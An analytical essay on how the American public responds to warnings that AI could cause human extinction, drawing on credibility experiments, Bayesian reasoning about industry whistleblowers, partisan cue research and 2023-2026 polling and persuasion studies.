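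After the midterm elections, an opinion article in Dossier asked why AI executives keep building AI if the dangers are grave. The writer, who supports AI, accused Amodei of frightening the public while preparing to sell shares in his company. The article also claimed that Americans had voted against Amodei's "creepy brand" of AI, though polls suggest that AI decided few votes.

The closest experimental evidence on this question comes from climate science. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) summarises a 2016 study in which Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber had Americans read about a climate researcher who advised an audience to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport. They varied what participants learned about the researcher's own habits, then measured the researcher's credibility on a scale from −1 to +1. A researcher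 with a modest home and a low energy bill scored 0.55 on average, and one with a large home and a high bill scored 0.00. The gap was large even among people who considered climate change important.

The same team repeated the test with 3,646 people in 2017 and got scores of 0.51 and 0.07. *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019) also found that the researcher's energy bill affected support for public policies he recommended, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power, even though his own energy use would not change how well a carbon tax works.

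Part of the credibility gap comes from how the team measured it. Participants rated six statements, including one that the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice, which the story had just told them. The scale spans 2 points and weights the statements equally, so this one could move the average by at most 0.33. It could therefore explain most, but not all, of the 0.44 gap in the later study. The participants were also younger and more liberal than Americans in general. However, evidence from real behaviour supports the main finding. Attari and colleagues cite a study in which people who campaigned for solar panels persuaded far more people to install them if they had installed their own.

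Audiences seem to accept some excuses. According to Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, participants reacted more strongly to a researcher's energy use at home than to his flights, although the flights did more damage to the climate. Attari and colleagues suggest that people may see flying as part of the job. AI leaders can offer the excuse that somebody else would build the technology anyway. Elon Musk has given this reason for taking part, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The paper describes companies that fear a catastrophe as stuck in a collective action problem, in which each might prefer that everyone stop but would gain little by stopping alone. It is unknown whether the public accepts this excuse as readily as it accepts a researcher's flight to a conference. It may not, because a leading AI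 company is creating part of the danger it warns about, whereas one researcher's house adds almost nothing to global warming.

The charge of hypocrisy can also mean two things. One is that the executives don't believe their own warnings, which would be a good reason to ignore those warnings. The other is that they believe the warnings and are taking the risk anyway, which would be a reason to stop them but not to doubt the danger.

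In a second experiment, Attari and colleagues found that a researcher who had used a lot of energy regained much of his credibility by cutting back. The closest parallel among AI researchers is Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full time.

### Trust in companies and in scientists

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans how much they trust the leaders of AI companies. 74% said not so much (29%) or none at all (45%), while 21% said some and 3% said a lot.

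In the same poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% must have both had this concern and distrusted the leaders. Distrust doesn't prevent people from worrying, and some may distrust the leaders because they take the danger seriously. The poll also found that 86% wanted companies to have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. These respondents may believe the warnings but not want the companies to judge their own safety.

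Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), published in July, is often compared with this poll but measured something broader, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. It found that 27% trusted businesses a lot or some, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Republicans remained the most trusting political group, but their share fell from 41% to 35%. Overall trust was still above the 21% that Gallup (2025) reported for 2023.

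Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank screening loan applications, and concerns conduct rather than honesty. A person can expect a company to behave recklessly and still believe what its chief executive says about the danger. Neither pollster asked directly whether people believe such statements.

Questions about how people view AI scientists come closer to measuring the two parts of credibility. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) uses national surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center to compare views of AI scientists with views of climate scientists and scientists in general. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 5, where higher is more favourable.

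| Quality | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

AI scientists score 0.26 points lower than scientists in general on competence and 0.59 points lower on trustworthiness. The public mostly accepts that they know their subject but is less sure of their honesty and values. Their lowest score is for unintended consequences, so the poor opinion of them partly reflects worry about AI. Respondents had to decide for themselves who counts as an AI scientist, and someone picturing a professor may have answered differently from someone picturing an engineer at OpenAI.

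AI scientists have one advantage over climate scientists, which is that they divide the public less along political lines. On the overall measure, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but the difference for AI scientists was 0.28 points. In early 2025, neither liberals nor conservatives had rejected AI scientists as a group. Walter and colleagues found no significant change in opinions of AI scientists between 2024 and 2025, but the surveys came before the incidents and warnings of 2026.

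These ratings don't show how much a speaker's identity changes the effect of a message. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested this on a different subject, AI's effect on the environment, with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI saves energy and others that it uses as much as whole countries, and the text came from either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's expectations of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The messenger affected only one of the many outcomes they measured, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, that could easily be chance.

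The messenger may still matter for AI. The journalist in the experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so readers may have thought of both texts as coming from scientists. Neither messenger was selling anything or giving anything up, whereas the public arguments of 2026 concern speakers who stand to gain or lose a great deal. No published experiment seems to have tested how people respond to the same extinction warning from a company head, an independent professor and an employee who has resigned.

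### Are the warnings advertising?

In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product and turns them into fears. He mainly criticized academics and journalists. On this view, a critic who warns that a chatbot will soon outwit humanity is repeating the manufacturer's claim that the chatbot is astonishingly powerful.

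Others argue that alarm about AI serves the companies themselves. Andrew Ng told an audience in New Delhi that frightening claims help businesses in three ways, NDTV Profit reports: they get people talking, convince investors that the technology must be powerful, and encourage governments to pass rules against AI models that anyone can download for free, which compete with the companies' own. The computer scientist Wendy Hall similarly told the BBC that some of the alarm could be marketing ahead of stock market debuts.

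Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, is more cautious. He accepts that the risks may be real and the warnings sincere, but argues that the warnings are still part of a sales pitch, "intentional or not". His reasoning is that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. A lot of money is at stake. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026). The article also quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who called the warnings part fundraising and probably part ego, but adds that they could simply be honest.

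Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, calls the accusations of a corporate plot "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very foolish.

Alexander's evidence on outside experts includes the AI Impacts survey, where the median estimate was 10% and 72% of the researchers wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Most of the researchers worked at universities. This refutes the claim that companies invented the fear, but it doesn't show that outsiders are as worried as company staff, because Alexander doesn't compare the two groups. He also presents Hinton as unaffiliated with a major AI company, although Hinton had worked for Google for ten years when he resigned.

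Other surveys show that outside experts have many different worries. The 272 specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* each chose the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% chose the top category, weapons and cyberattacks, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities, the category nearest to a loss of control, got 21.6%. A question about extinction with no time limit might have produced a different order. Still, a substantial group of independent specialists, though not the profession as a whole, shares the concern of a company head who warns about extinction.

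Alexander's evidence on the leaders' earlier views varies in strength. Sam Altman's early warning came only ten months before he co-founded OpenAI. Its founders cited the danger as a reason to join and fund it, so his warning could have helped OpenAI. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had an AI business, and later agreed to donate $10 million to safety work. The evidence is strongest for Amodei, who was debating the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. He did not found Anthropic until 2021, so it is hard to see how he could have been preparing a share sale.

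These dates make it unlikely that the leaders invented their fears to sell a product, but they don't explain why a company publicises those fears now. A chief executive sincerely believes many things about AI and chooses which ones to mention in interviews. If talk of extinction attracts investors, companies whose leaders talk about it will grow faster and get more attention, even if nobody lies. Alexander's argument is therefore strong against Ng's claim of a deliberate tactic but much weaker against Serazio's.

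Former insiders also describe the belief as sincere. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Congress that people outside the industry often treat talk of human-level AI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while the companies' scientists and engineers pursue it as an entirely serious goal. She had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so she had little reason to flatter the company. But people can believe the technology will be powerful without believing it will be deadly.

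Alexander's point about foolishness has some support too. Most Americans distrust AI leaders and want outside standards, which is a poor result for a publicity campaign. But voters and investors are different audiences, and the same interview can raise a company's valuation while reducing public goodwill toward it.

The charge about regulation is easier to test because it predicts which laws the companies should support. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models, but the governor vetoed it. Companies and researchers who favoured free models objected strongly to the bill, so a large firm trying to crush such competition might have welcomed it. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic pressed for a weaker version and then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, while Musk supported it. These positions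 don't look like a joint effort to get regulated, though a company could want strict rules for its rivals and lenient ones for itself.

People who dismiss the danger also have financial interests. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips to AI companies. Ng invests in start-ups that build products on AI models and benefit when some of those models are free. If a financial interest disqualified a speaker, the public would have to ignore many of the best-informed people on both sides.

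### How far should a warning change a listener's mind?

A listener can account for a speaker's interests without deciding whether he is lying. She needs to estimate how many times more likely he would be to give this warning if the danger were real than if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her prior odds that the danger is real by that ratio.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a listener starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. A company head who gains publicity from warnings might give one with a probability of 80% if the danger is real and 60% if it isn't. Hearing that warning multiplies her odds by 1.33 and raises her belief to 13%. Someone who would lose a great deal by speaking out might do so with a probability of 20% if the danger is real but only 2% if it isn't. That person's warning would multiply her original odds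 by 10 and raise her belief from 10% to 53%.

The company head's warning should raise the listener's belief only a little, because she would probably have heard it whether or not AI is dangerous. It should lower her belief below 10% only if he is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. A listener who detects a sales pitch therefore has reason to stay near her starting point, but the pitch is not evidence that AI is safe.

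### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon seems like a speaker whose warning should count for a lot. When he left Anthropic, he accused the industry of "gambling with our lives" and likely gave up millions of dollars in equity. Daniel Kokotajlo had similarly risked about $2 million in equity in 2024, when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it.

The sacrifice is strong evidence that Coxon meant what he said. He may have gained attention and the respect of people who share his views, but most people would not give up millions of dollars for that. He is also a good witness on the charge that such warnings are publicity. He wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Because he had worked alongside such people, his account of what they believe deserves more weight than his opinion of whether they are right.

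Even if the resignation proves that Coxon believes the danger is real, the listener still needs to know how reliable such beliefs are. If 30% of researchers in his position would become convinced when the danger is real, and 20% when it isn't, the ratio is only 1.5, and her belief in the danger rises from 10% to 14%, far short of 53%. Giving up more money would not help, because she is already sure that he holds the belief, and a larger sacrifice wouldn't make it more reliable.

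A ratio of 10 would require researchers to be ten times as likely to become convinced in a world where the danger is real than in one where it is not. That is hard to defend when well-informed specialists disagree so much. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company attracts people who already worry about AI, so some of its staff would probably become convinced of the danger whether or not it was real.

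There is a further problem in how the public came to hear of Coxon. AI companies employ thousands of people, and journalists report on the few who resign in protest. Suppose there are 3,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning publicly in a given year if there is no danger, and a 1 in 100 chance if there is. For any one employee picked in advance, a resignation is ten times likelier if the danger is real. But if there is no danger, the chance that at least one of the 3,000 resigns is already

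$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 95\%.$$

If the danger is real, the chance that an employee will resign is almost 100%, but it is nearly as high if the danger isn't real. Someone who learns only that an employee has resigned should therefore raise her belief that the danger is real from 10% to about 10.5%.

She would learn more from the number of resignations. With these figures, she should expect about three a year if there is no danger and about 30 if there is. Alexander says that dozens of people besides Coxon have left AI companies to raise the alarm or campaign against AI, but they left several companies over several years, and some of them influenced one another. Nobody knows how many would have left anyway. Most of their colleagues stayed, which is weak evidence against the danger, since staying also let them keep their salaries and shares.

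## Do people follow politicians rather than specialists?

Before September 2026, probably few Americans had heard of Jacob Coxon or Evan Hubinger, but nearly all had an opinion of Donald Trump. When Trump takes a position on AI, his supporters can adopt it and his opponents can adopt the opposite without either group learning anything about the technology. Political scientists call this kind of signal an elite cue. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of attitudes to legal immigration, reviews evidence that these cues work best on complex issues and on people who know little about politics. It also cites a finding that citizens often disagree with experts when a politician they favour challenges the expert view.

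### Who hears a warning, and who accepts it

John Zaller set out the standard account of how cues work in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. For a message to change someone's opinion, she first has to receive it, which depends on how much attention she pays to politics. Then she has to accept it. People tend to reject messages that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. The chance that a message changes her mind is therefore

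$$P(\text{change}) = P(\text{receive}) \times P(\text{accept} \mid \text{receive})$$

Suppose a prominent Democrat warns that AI could cause human extinction, and Republican leaders dismiss the idea. The table uses invented probabilities to show what Zaller's account predicts for the warning.

| Attention to politics | Receive the warning | Democrats who accept it, if they receive it | Democrats who change their minds | Republicans who accept it, if they receive it | Republicans who change their minds |
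|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 8% | 60% | 6% |
| Middling | 50% | 80% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| High | 90% | 80% | 72% | 10% | 9% |

Nearly all of the most attentive Republicans hear the warning, but they also recognise who it comes from, and few accept it. Republicans who pay moderate attention are the easiest to persuade. The gap between the parties is two points among the least attentive voters and 63 points among the most attentive.

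If leaders of both parties gave the same warning, attentive people on both sides would shift their views in the same direction. Zaller found both agreement and division of this kind in opinion about the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most American leaders backed the war, support was highest among politically attentive people, whether they leaned towards peace or military force. By 1970 the leaders had split, and attentive people had split with them. According to research cited in *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research*, college-educated Democrats and Republicans also tend to differ more than less educated ones do when party leaders openly disagree about a policy, because they are better at recognising their own side's cues.

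When politicians stay silent, most people receive no message and form no settled view. They answer pollsters with whatever comes to mind, which is one reason small changes in wording can move results so much. Until recently, AI was such an issue. *How new issues become polarized* found that American state legislators in both parties at first supported AI policy, including fairly controversial kinds of regulation, partly because they had no established party cues to follow.

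### What moved opinion on climate change

Politicians and specialists have competed for decades to shape public belief about climate change. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins (2012) combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly index of Americans' concern about it. They then tested six possible explanations for changes in the index: extreme weather, scientific information, news coverage, politicians' words and votes, advocacy groups' campaigns and the state of the economy.

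Politicians and the economy had the largest effects. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress called for action and fell when Republicans voted against environmental measures. News coverage also mattered, but how much there was depended largely on politicians and the economy. New scientific information had a minimal effect, and extreme weather had none.

The study covers only 36 quarters, which is not much data for separating half a dozen influences that often changed together. Politicians may also speak up because they see that voters are worried. And senators who call for climate action are often repeating what scientists have told them, so some of the influence that the study attributes to politicians began with specialists.

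An index for the whole country can't show whether the two parties' voters reacted differently. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula addressed this by analysing several decades of American news about climate change. Democratic politicians appeared in it more often than Republican ones and took a clearer position. The Democrats' statements became common in the news before Republican voters turned sceptical, so Merkley and Stecula concluded that many Republicans had reacted against Democrats rather than simply following sceptics in their own party. The timing doesn't prove this, because proposals for costly climate policies also multiplied in those years and could have made Republicans sceptical. But if Merkley and Stecula are right, a warning about AI could lose support among one party's voters merely because the other party takes it up.

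Specialists may avoid some of this reaction by speaking for themselves. *Endorsements vs. information* reports experiments during the Covid-19 pandemic on ways to encourage vaccination and mask-wearing. Endorsements by partisan figures often made people less willing to be vaccinated, and one from Trump widened the gap between the two sides. Expert guidance and non-partisan information often worked and rarely divided people. But medical experts largely agreed about the vaccines, so each side heard much the same guidance. AI researchers disagree enough for either party to find a distinguished one who supports its position.

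### When a leader and an argument disagree

People still pay attention to arguments. *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock, 2011) compared the effects of policy content and party positions in two experiments. In the first, as summarised by The Journalist's Resource, 2,473 Democrats and Republicans read an article about either a liberal or a conservative healthcare policy, and only some of the articles mentioned where the parties stood. The content of the policy affected opinions much more than the parties' positions did.

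In the second experiment, with 3,713 people, adding the sentence "Democrats oppose this policy" shifted attitudes by 9%. Swapping the liberal policy for the conservative one, or the reverse, shifted them by 21%. That comparison depends partly on how different Bullock made the two policies, since a smaller change in content would presumably have had a smaller effect. The results also differed by party. Content affected Democrats far more than party cues did. Among Republicans, the two had almost equal effects in the first experiment, and cues had a slightly larger effect in the second.

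Bullock's participants knew much more about the policy than most voters do, because they had just read about it. They also did not have to weigh an argument against their own leader's position. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested that conflict with 48 messages on 24 issues. According to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, in September 2021 more than 5,000 people who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden each gave their opinions on five of the issues. Before each answer they saw their leader's position, an argument against that position, both or neither.

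For example, some Trump voters read that a Senate report had found waterboarding suspected terrorists rarely produced reliable intelligence. Some of them were also told that Trump supported waterboarding. The argument changed their views about as much as it changed the views of those who weren't told, whereas it should have had less effect on them if loyalty made people unreceptive to opposing arguments. The results were similar across the other issues and for Biden voters. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, independently reanalysed the data and got the same result.

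The leader's position still mattered, often more than the argument did. People seem to have treated the two as separate pieces of evidence and added them up. In an invented example on the study's seven-point scale, an argument might move a voter up by 0.3 points and her leader's opposition might move her down by 0.5, leaving her 0.2 points lower than she started. A pollster who saw only her final answer would conclude that the argument had failed, even though she would have dropped the full 0.5 points without it.

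The experiment gave arguments a better chance of persuading people than they usually have in politics. *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) notes that participants learned only their leader's position, whereas outside the laboratory partisan media also supply reasons for it. Most of the issues, such as the death penalty and foreign aid, were also familiar, and a leader might have more influence on opinions about a new one.

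A recent experiment on solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, offers some evidence that a politician's endorsement does not determine people's views of a technology they know little about. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, people trusted a messenger from their own party more than one from the other, by 1.03 points out of 10 among Republicans and 1.26 among Democrats. But the messenger's party changed their support for the technology by only 0.37 and 0.41 points, respectively.

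### Trump, Sanders and Bannon

The parties have given less consistent cues about AI than about climate change. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, tried to stop states from passing their own AI laws, but failed after other Republicans withdrew their support. The Daily Herald reported that the idea divided the party again when Trump revived it late that year. Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, published on Schneier on Security, argues that the order made it clearer where each political camp stood on AI.

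In September 2026 the debate moved from state laws to human survival. Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race. Axios reported that Trump also dismissed the need for AI guardrails, saying the only one required was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. But Trump's ally Steve Bannon, like Sanders, called for federal action. On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, though the Associated Press reported that he still vowed never to "stifle" AI.

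A Trump supporter who followed all this could have concluded that the danger was exaggerated, that it was real but under control, or that the federal government should step in. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* notes that party cues sometimes have little impact, and cues this mixed gave Trump's supporters no single position to adopt.

The accord may have been the most influential of Trump's cues because it was the least expected. Afrouzi's *Is it the Message or the Messenger?* describes an experiment in which some people heard pro-immigrant and anti-immigrant speeches by Trump and Barack Obama, and others heard an actor read the same words. The leader's identity had an effect beyond the words only when he told his own party's supporters something they did not expect from him. If the same holds for AI, Trump's praise for the industry should not have changed many Republican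 minds, but his agreement to outside auditors might have. To detect such an effect, a pollster would have needed to ask Trump voters the same question before and after 29 September.

Neither party has clearly won the public's trust on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a September poll by the New York Times and Siena in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more. By October, few Americans thought either party had an advantage, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

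### How far apart are the two sides?

Some polls from 2026 show a wide political gap over AI, and others show almost none. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that liberals have become much more worried since 2023, while conservatives' level of worry has hardly changed. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down Politico's September survey by 2024 vote. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) covers AI in daily life. For *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), YouGov asked respondents how serious the risks of AI are.

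| Poll | Answer | Left | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | −3 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | The same | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 56% of Democrats | 49% of Republicans | 7 |
| Politico/Public First, in The Blaze, September 2026 | AI will "almost certainly" destroy humanity | 17% of Harris voters | 17% of Trump voters | 0 |
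| The same | Pause AI development | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters | 14 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | The risks of AI are "very serious" | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 |
| AP-NORC, in Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | AI is developing "too fast" | About three quarters of Democrats | About half of Republicans | About 25 |

Harris and Trump voters in Politico's poll seem to disagree about the danger of AI roughly as much as they disagree about the remedy. The same share of each group, 17%, chose the most extreme answer, which attracted attention because it seemed to show that the two sides feared AI equally and differed only over what to do. But a further 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters called the risk "significant", so 43% and 34% chose one of the top two answers. With "moderate" included, the figures are 72% and 61%. If Public First interviewed about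 700 voters on each side, each of these gaps has a margin of error of about five points, so the 11-point gap in perceived risk and the 14-point gap over a pause are too close to tell apart.

CBS News concluded from a YouGov poll of 16 to 18 September that views of AI don't closely follow partisanship. Yet YouGov's own poll of 18 to 21 September found the 24-point gap over whether the risks are "very serious". Public opinion can't have changed that much in a few days, so the difference must come mainly from the questions and from what each organisation counts as closely following partisanship. Both findings could be true if most people in both parties worry about AI but Democrats are more likely to choose the strongest answer.

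The size of the partisan gap also depends on whether a pollster compares parties or ideologies. Pew found that between 2023 and 2026 the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It hardly changed among moderates in either party. Each party contains many moderates, so comparing all Democrats with all Republicans gives a gap of only seven points. YouGov's comparison of liberals with conservatives leaves moderates out, which helps to explain why its gap is larger.

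Conservative Republicans in Pew's surveys became less concerned about AI in daily life, but conservatives in YouGov's surveys remained as worried as before about the end of humanity. This may be because a person can enjoy using a chatbot at work and still fear what a later system might do. Alternatively, conservatives' fear of extinction may have fallen by June, when Pew asked its question, and risen again after alarming news that summer.

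### Did politicians cause the gap?

The political gap is recent. In October 2025, a Clearer Thinking study of 403 Americans found no significant relationship between people's politics and their overall concern about AI. Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI?* that conservatives were only slightly less worried about two of the 16 problems the study covered, inequality and discrimination. As late as March 2026, Republicans were more worried than voters overall that AI would eventually take control of humans. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 58% of Republicans and 63% of people who called themselves very conservative were very or extremely concerned about this, compared with 52% of all voters.

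That timing only roughly fits the idea that politicians drove people apart. Republicans' concern about AI in daily life fell from 59% in 2023 to 55% in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Democrats' concern stayed at 46% in those two years, then rose to 51% in 2025 and 56% in 2026, as Trump championed the industry. Liberals may have been reacting against him, much as Merkley and Stecula think Republicans reacted against Democrats on the climate. Pew also found that the most committed people moved first, which Zaller's account predicts because they tend to follow politics closely.

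Less attentive people are likely to have weaker views. In Politico's poll, 22% of all adults didn't know whether to pause AI development, compared with 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters. So people who voted for neither candidate, most of whom presumably didn't vote at all, must have been unsure more often than either group.

Worry about jobs is another possible explanation. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% to 75%, while the share of Republicans barely changed, going from 70% to 68%. CBS found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Some Democrats may have started worrying about their work and later about humanity, without being influenced by Sanders. But party loyalty could also affect expectations about jobs, since people tend to be gloomier about the economy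 when the other party is in power.

If voters combine arguments and cues as Tappin and colleagues found, the conservatives' figures may have held steady, at 45% and 44%, because two effects offset each other. Conservatives heard the same warnings from researchers and company heads as liberals did, and those warnings could have raised their concern while Trump's enthusiasm for AI lowered it. Liberals had no similar influence lowering theirs. It is equally possible that conservatives paid little attention to either the warnings or Trump, and the polls do not show which explanation is right.

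An experiment could test whether people follow politicians by showing them the same AI proposal under different politicians' names. Most published tests have studied something slightly different. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* compares agreement with statements by Pope Leo XIV, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the technology investor Marc Andreessen. Voters agreed less with Andreessen, but the statements differed, so the result doesn't show how much the names mattered. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports an experiment in several countries with competing political narratives about AI and the economy. The narratives shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but made them less willing to take political action and less likely to support extreme petitions. These results suggest that party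 conflict over AI would not necessarily inflame voters, at least where the dispute is about jobs and money.

### Where voters disagree with their own leaders

When Trump urged Congress in late 2025 to block state AI laws, possibly by adding the measure to a defence bill, 43% of his voters opposed doing so and 25% supported it, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*. Almost a third were unsure, and many of those who answered may not have known what Trump wanted. In Zaller's terms, they may never have received the message, so the poll isn't clear evidence that they rejected their leader's cue. The institute also campaigns against such a ban, which is a reason to look for similar results elsewhere.

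In several polls, most Republicans have supported a government role in controlling AI. Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. In it, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats wanted a formal government review of the most advanced models before release. University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey in which people heard the argument that regulation would harm innovation. Many found it convincing, but majorities of both parties still favoured all five regulatory proposals they considered. The White House had just published a plan that opposed such regulation. In the October AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, including most Republicans, thought it highly important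 for the government to keep AI under human control.

These majorities could shrink if party leaders take more clearly opposing positions. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who they expect to win and lose economically from AI. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, explains that these beliefs already tend to follow political divisions, which politicians could easily exploit.

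Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman from Florida who opposes a blanket federal ban on state AI laws, told NOTUS that he didn't expect anyone to vote against his party over the disagreement.

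## What changes when people hear the argument itself?

Tappin and colleagues found that an argument can change voters' minds even when their own leader disagrees with it, but most of the arguments they tested were about familiar issues such as foreign aid. Since 2023, a few researchers and campaigners have shown people the case that AI could end humanity and recorded their views before and after. People usually came away more worried. But most of these studies were small, few had a comparison group, and the researchers rarely checked whether the effect lasted.

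### Articles and videos in 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory ran one of the first such studies. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (Georgiadis, 2023) reports on ten surveys of 50 people each, recruited through Prolific. Participants saw a news item about the danger of AI. The items included a video billed as Elon Musk's last warning, a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's fears, articles from Vox and Salon, and two articles from the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Before and after seeing the item, participants ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would do so.

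The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it an average of 4.8 points more than articles did, and women's estimates rose more than men's. On the ranking question, 40% of participants moved AI up their list or added it, and the share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the item.

The ranking result is the weaker of the two. Someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction is likely to think of AI when asked what could cause extinction. Georgiadis also counted only upward moves as an effect, so even random changes in people's answers would have looked like increased awareness. The average estimate reflects moves in both directions, but a few people can shift it a lot. If 15% of participants had jumped from 5% to 50% and nobody else had changed, the average would have risen by about the same 6.8 points.

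The study had no control group, and participants could easily guess what it was about. According to a comment under the observatory's *Paper Summary*, Prolific's members are unusually liberal and educated, and 74% of them had preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump. A follow-up, *AI X-risk in the News*, tested more items and added a scale from 0 to 10, but it too compared answers before and after.

Georgiadis did not measure how long the effect lasted, but cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. In experiments where chatbots argued with American voters about the 2024 presidential election, about a third of the initial shift remained more than a month later. At those rates, a rise of 6.8 points would shrink to between 2 and 3.5 points.

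Far more people say they have changed their minds than give a different estimate when researchers record one before and after. In a pilot experiment described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, 79% reported being more concerned and 80% more supportive of federal regulation. But people who have just been given a reason to worry may feel that "more concerned" is the expected answer.

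### An argument about music

In 2024, AI Impacts, the project behind the surveys of AI researchers, polled about 570 Americans in four rounds. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the poll as small and "scrappy". Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read a short argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points.

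One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, though it ranked third from the bottom at raising their estimates. If participants read as carelessly as this suggests, some of the changes after the real arguments were probably noise too. The arguments that people rated as compelling were also often not the ones that changed their estimates.

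The argument from expert opinion raised estimates least, although campaigners often use it. A reader of the poll suggested an explanation. The text told participants that experts give extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", but the median participant had started at 11%. Someone who starts at 11% and trusts experts has a good reason to lower her estimate. But chance could also have affected the ranking, since only about 45 people read each argument if AI Impacts divided the 500 evenly.

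Counterarguments made a larger difference. In the first round, each argument came with objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the objections, estimates rose slightly overall. Very few people took part, but the result resembles what Chong and Druckman found about opposing arguments on city growth. So a study that shows people only one side probably overstates how much the same argument would move them in a public debate.

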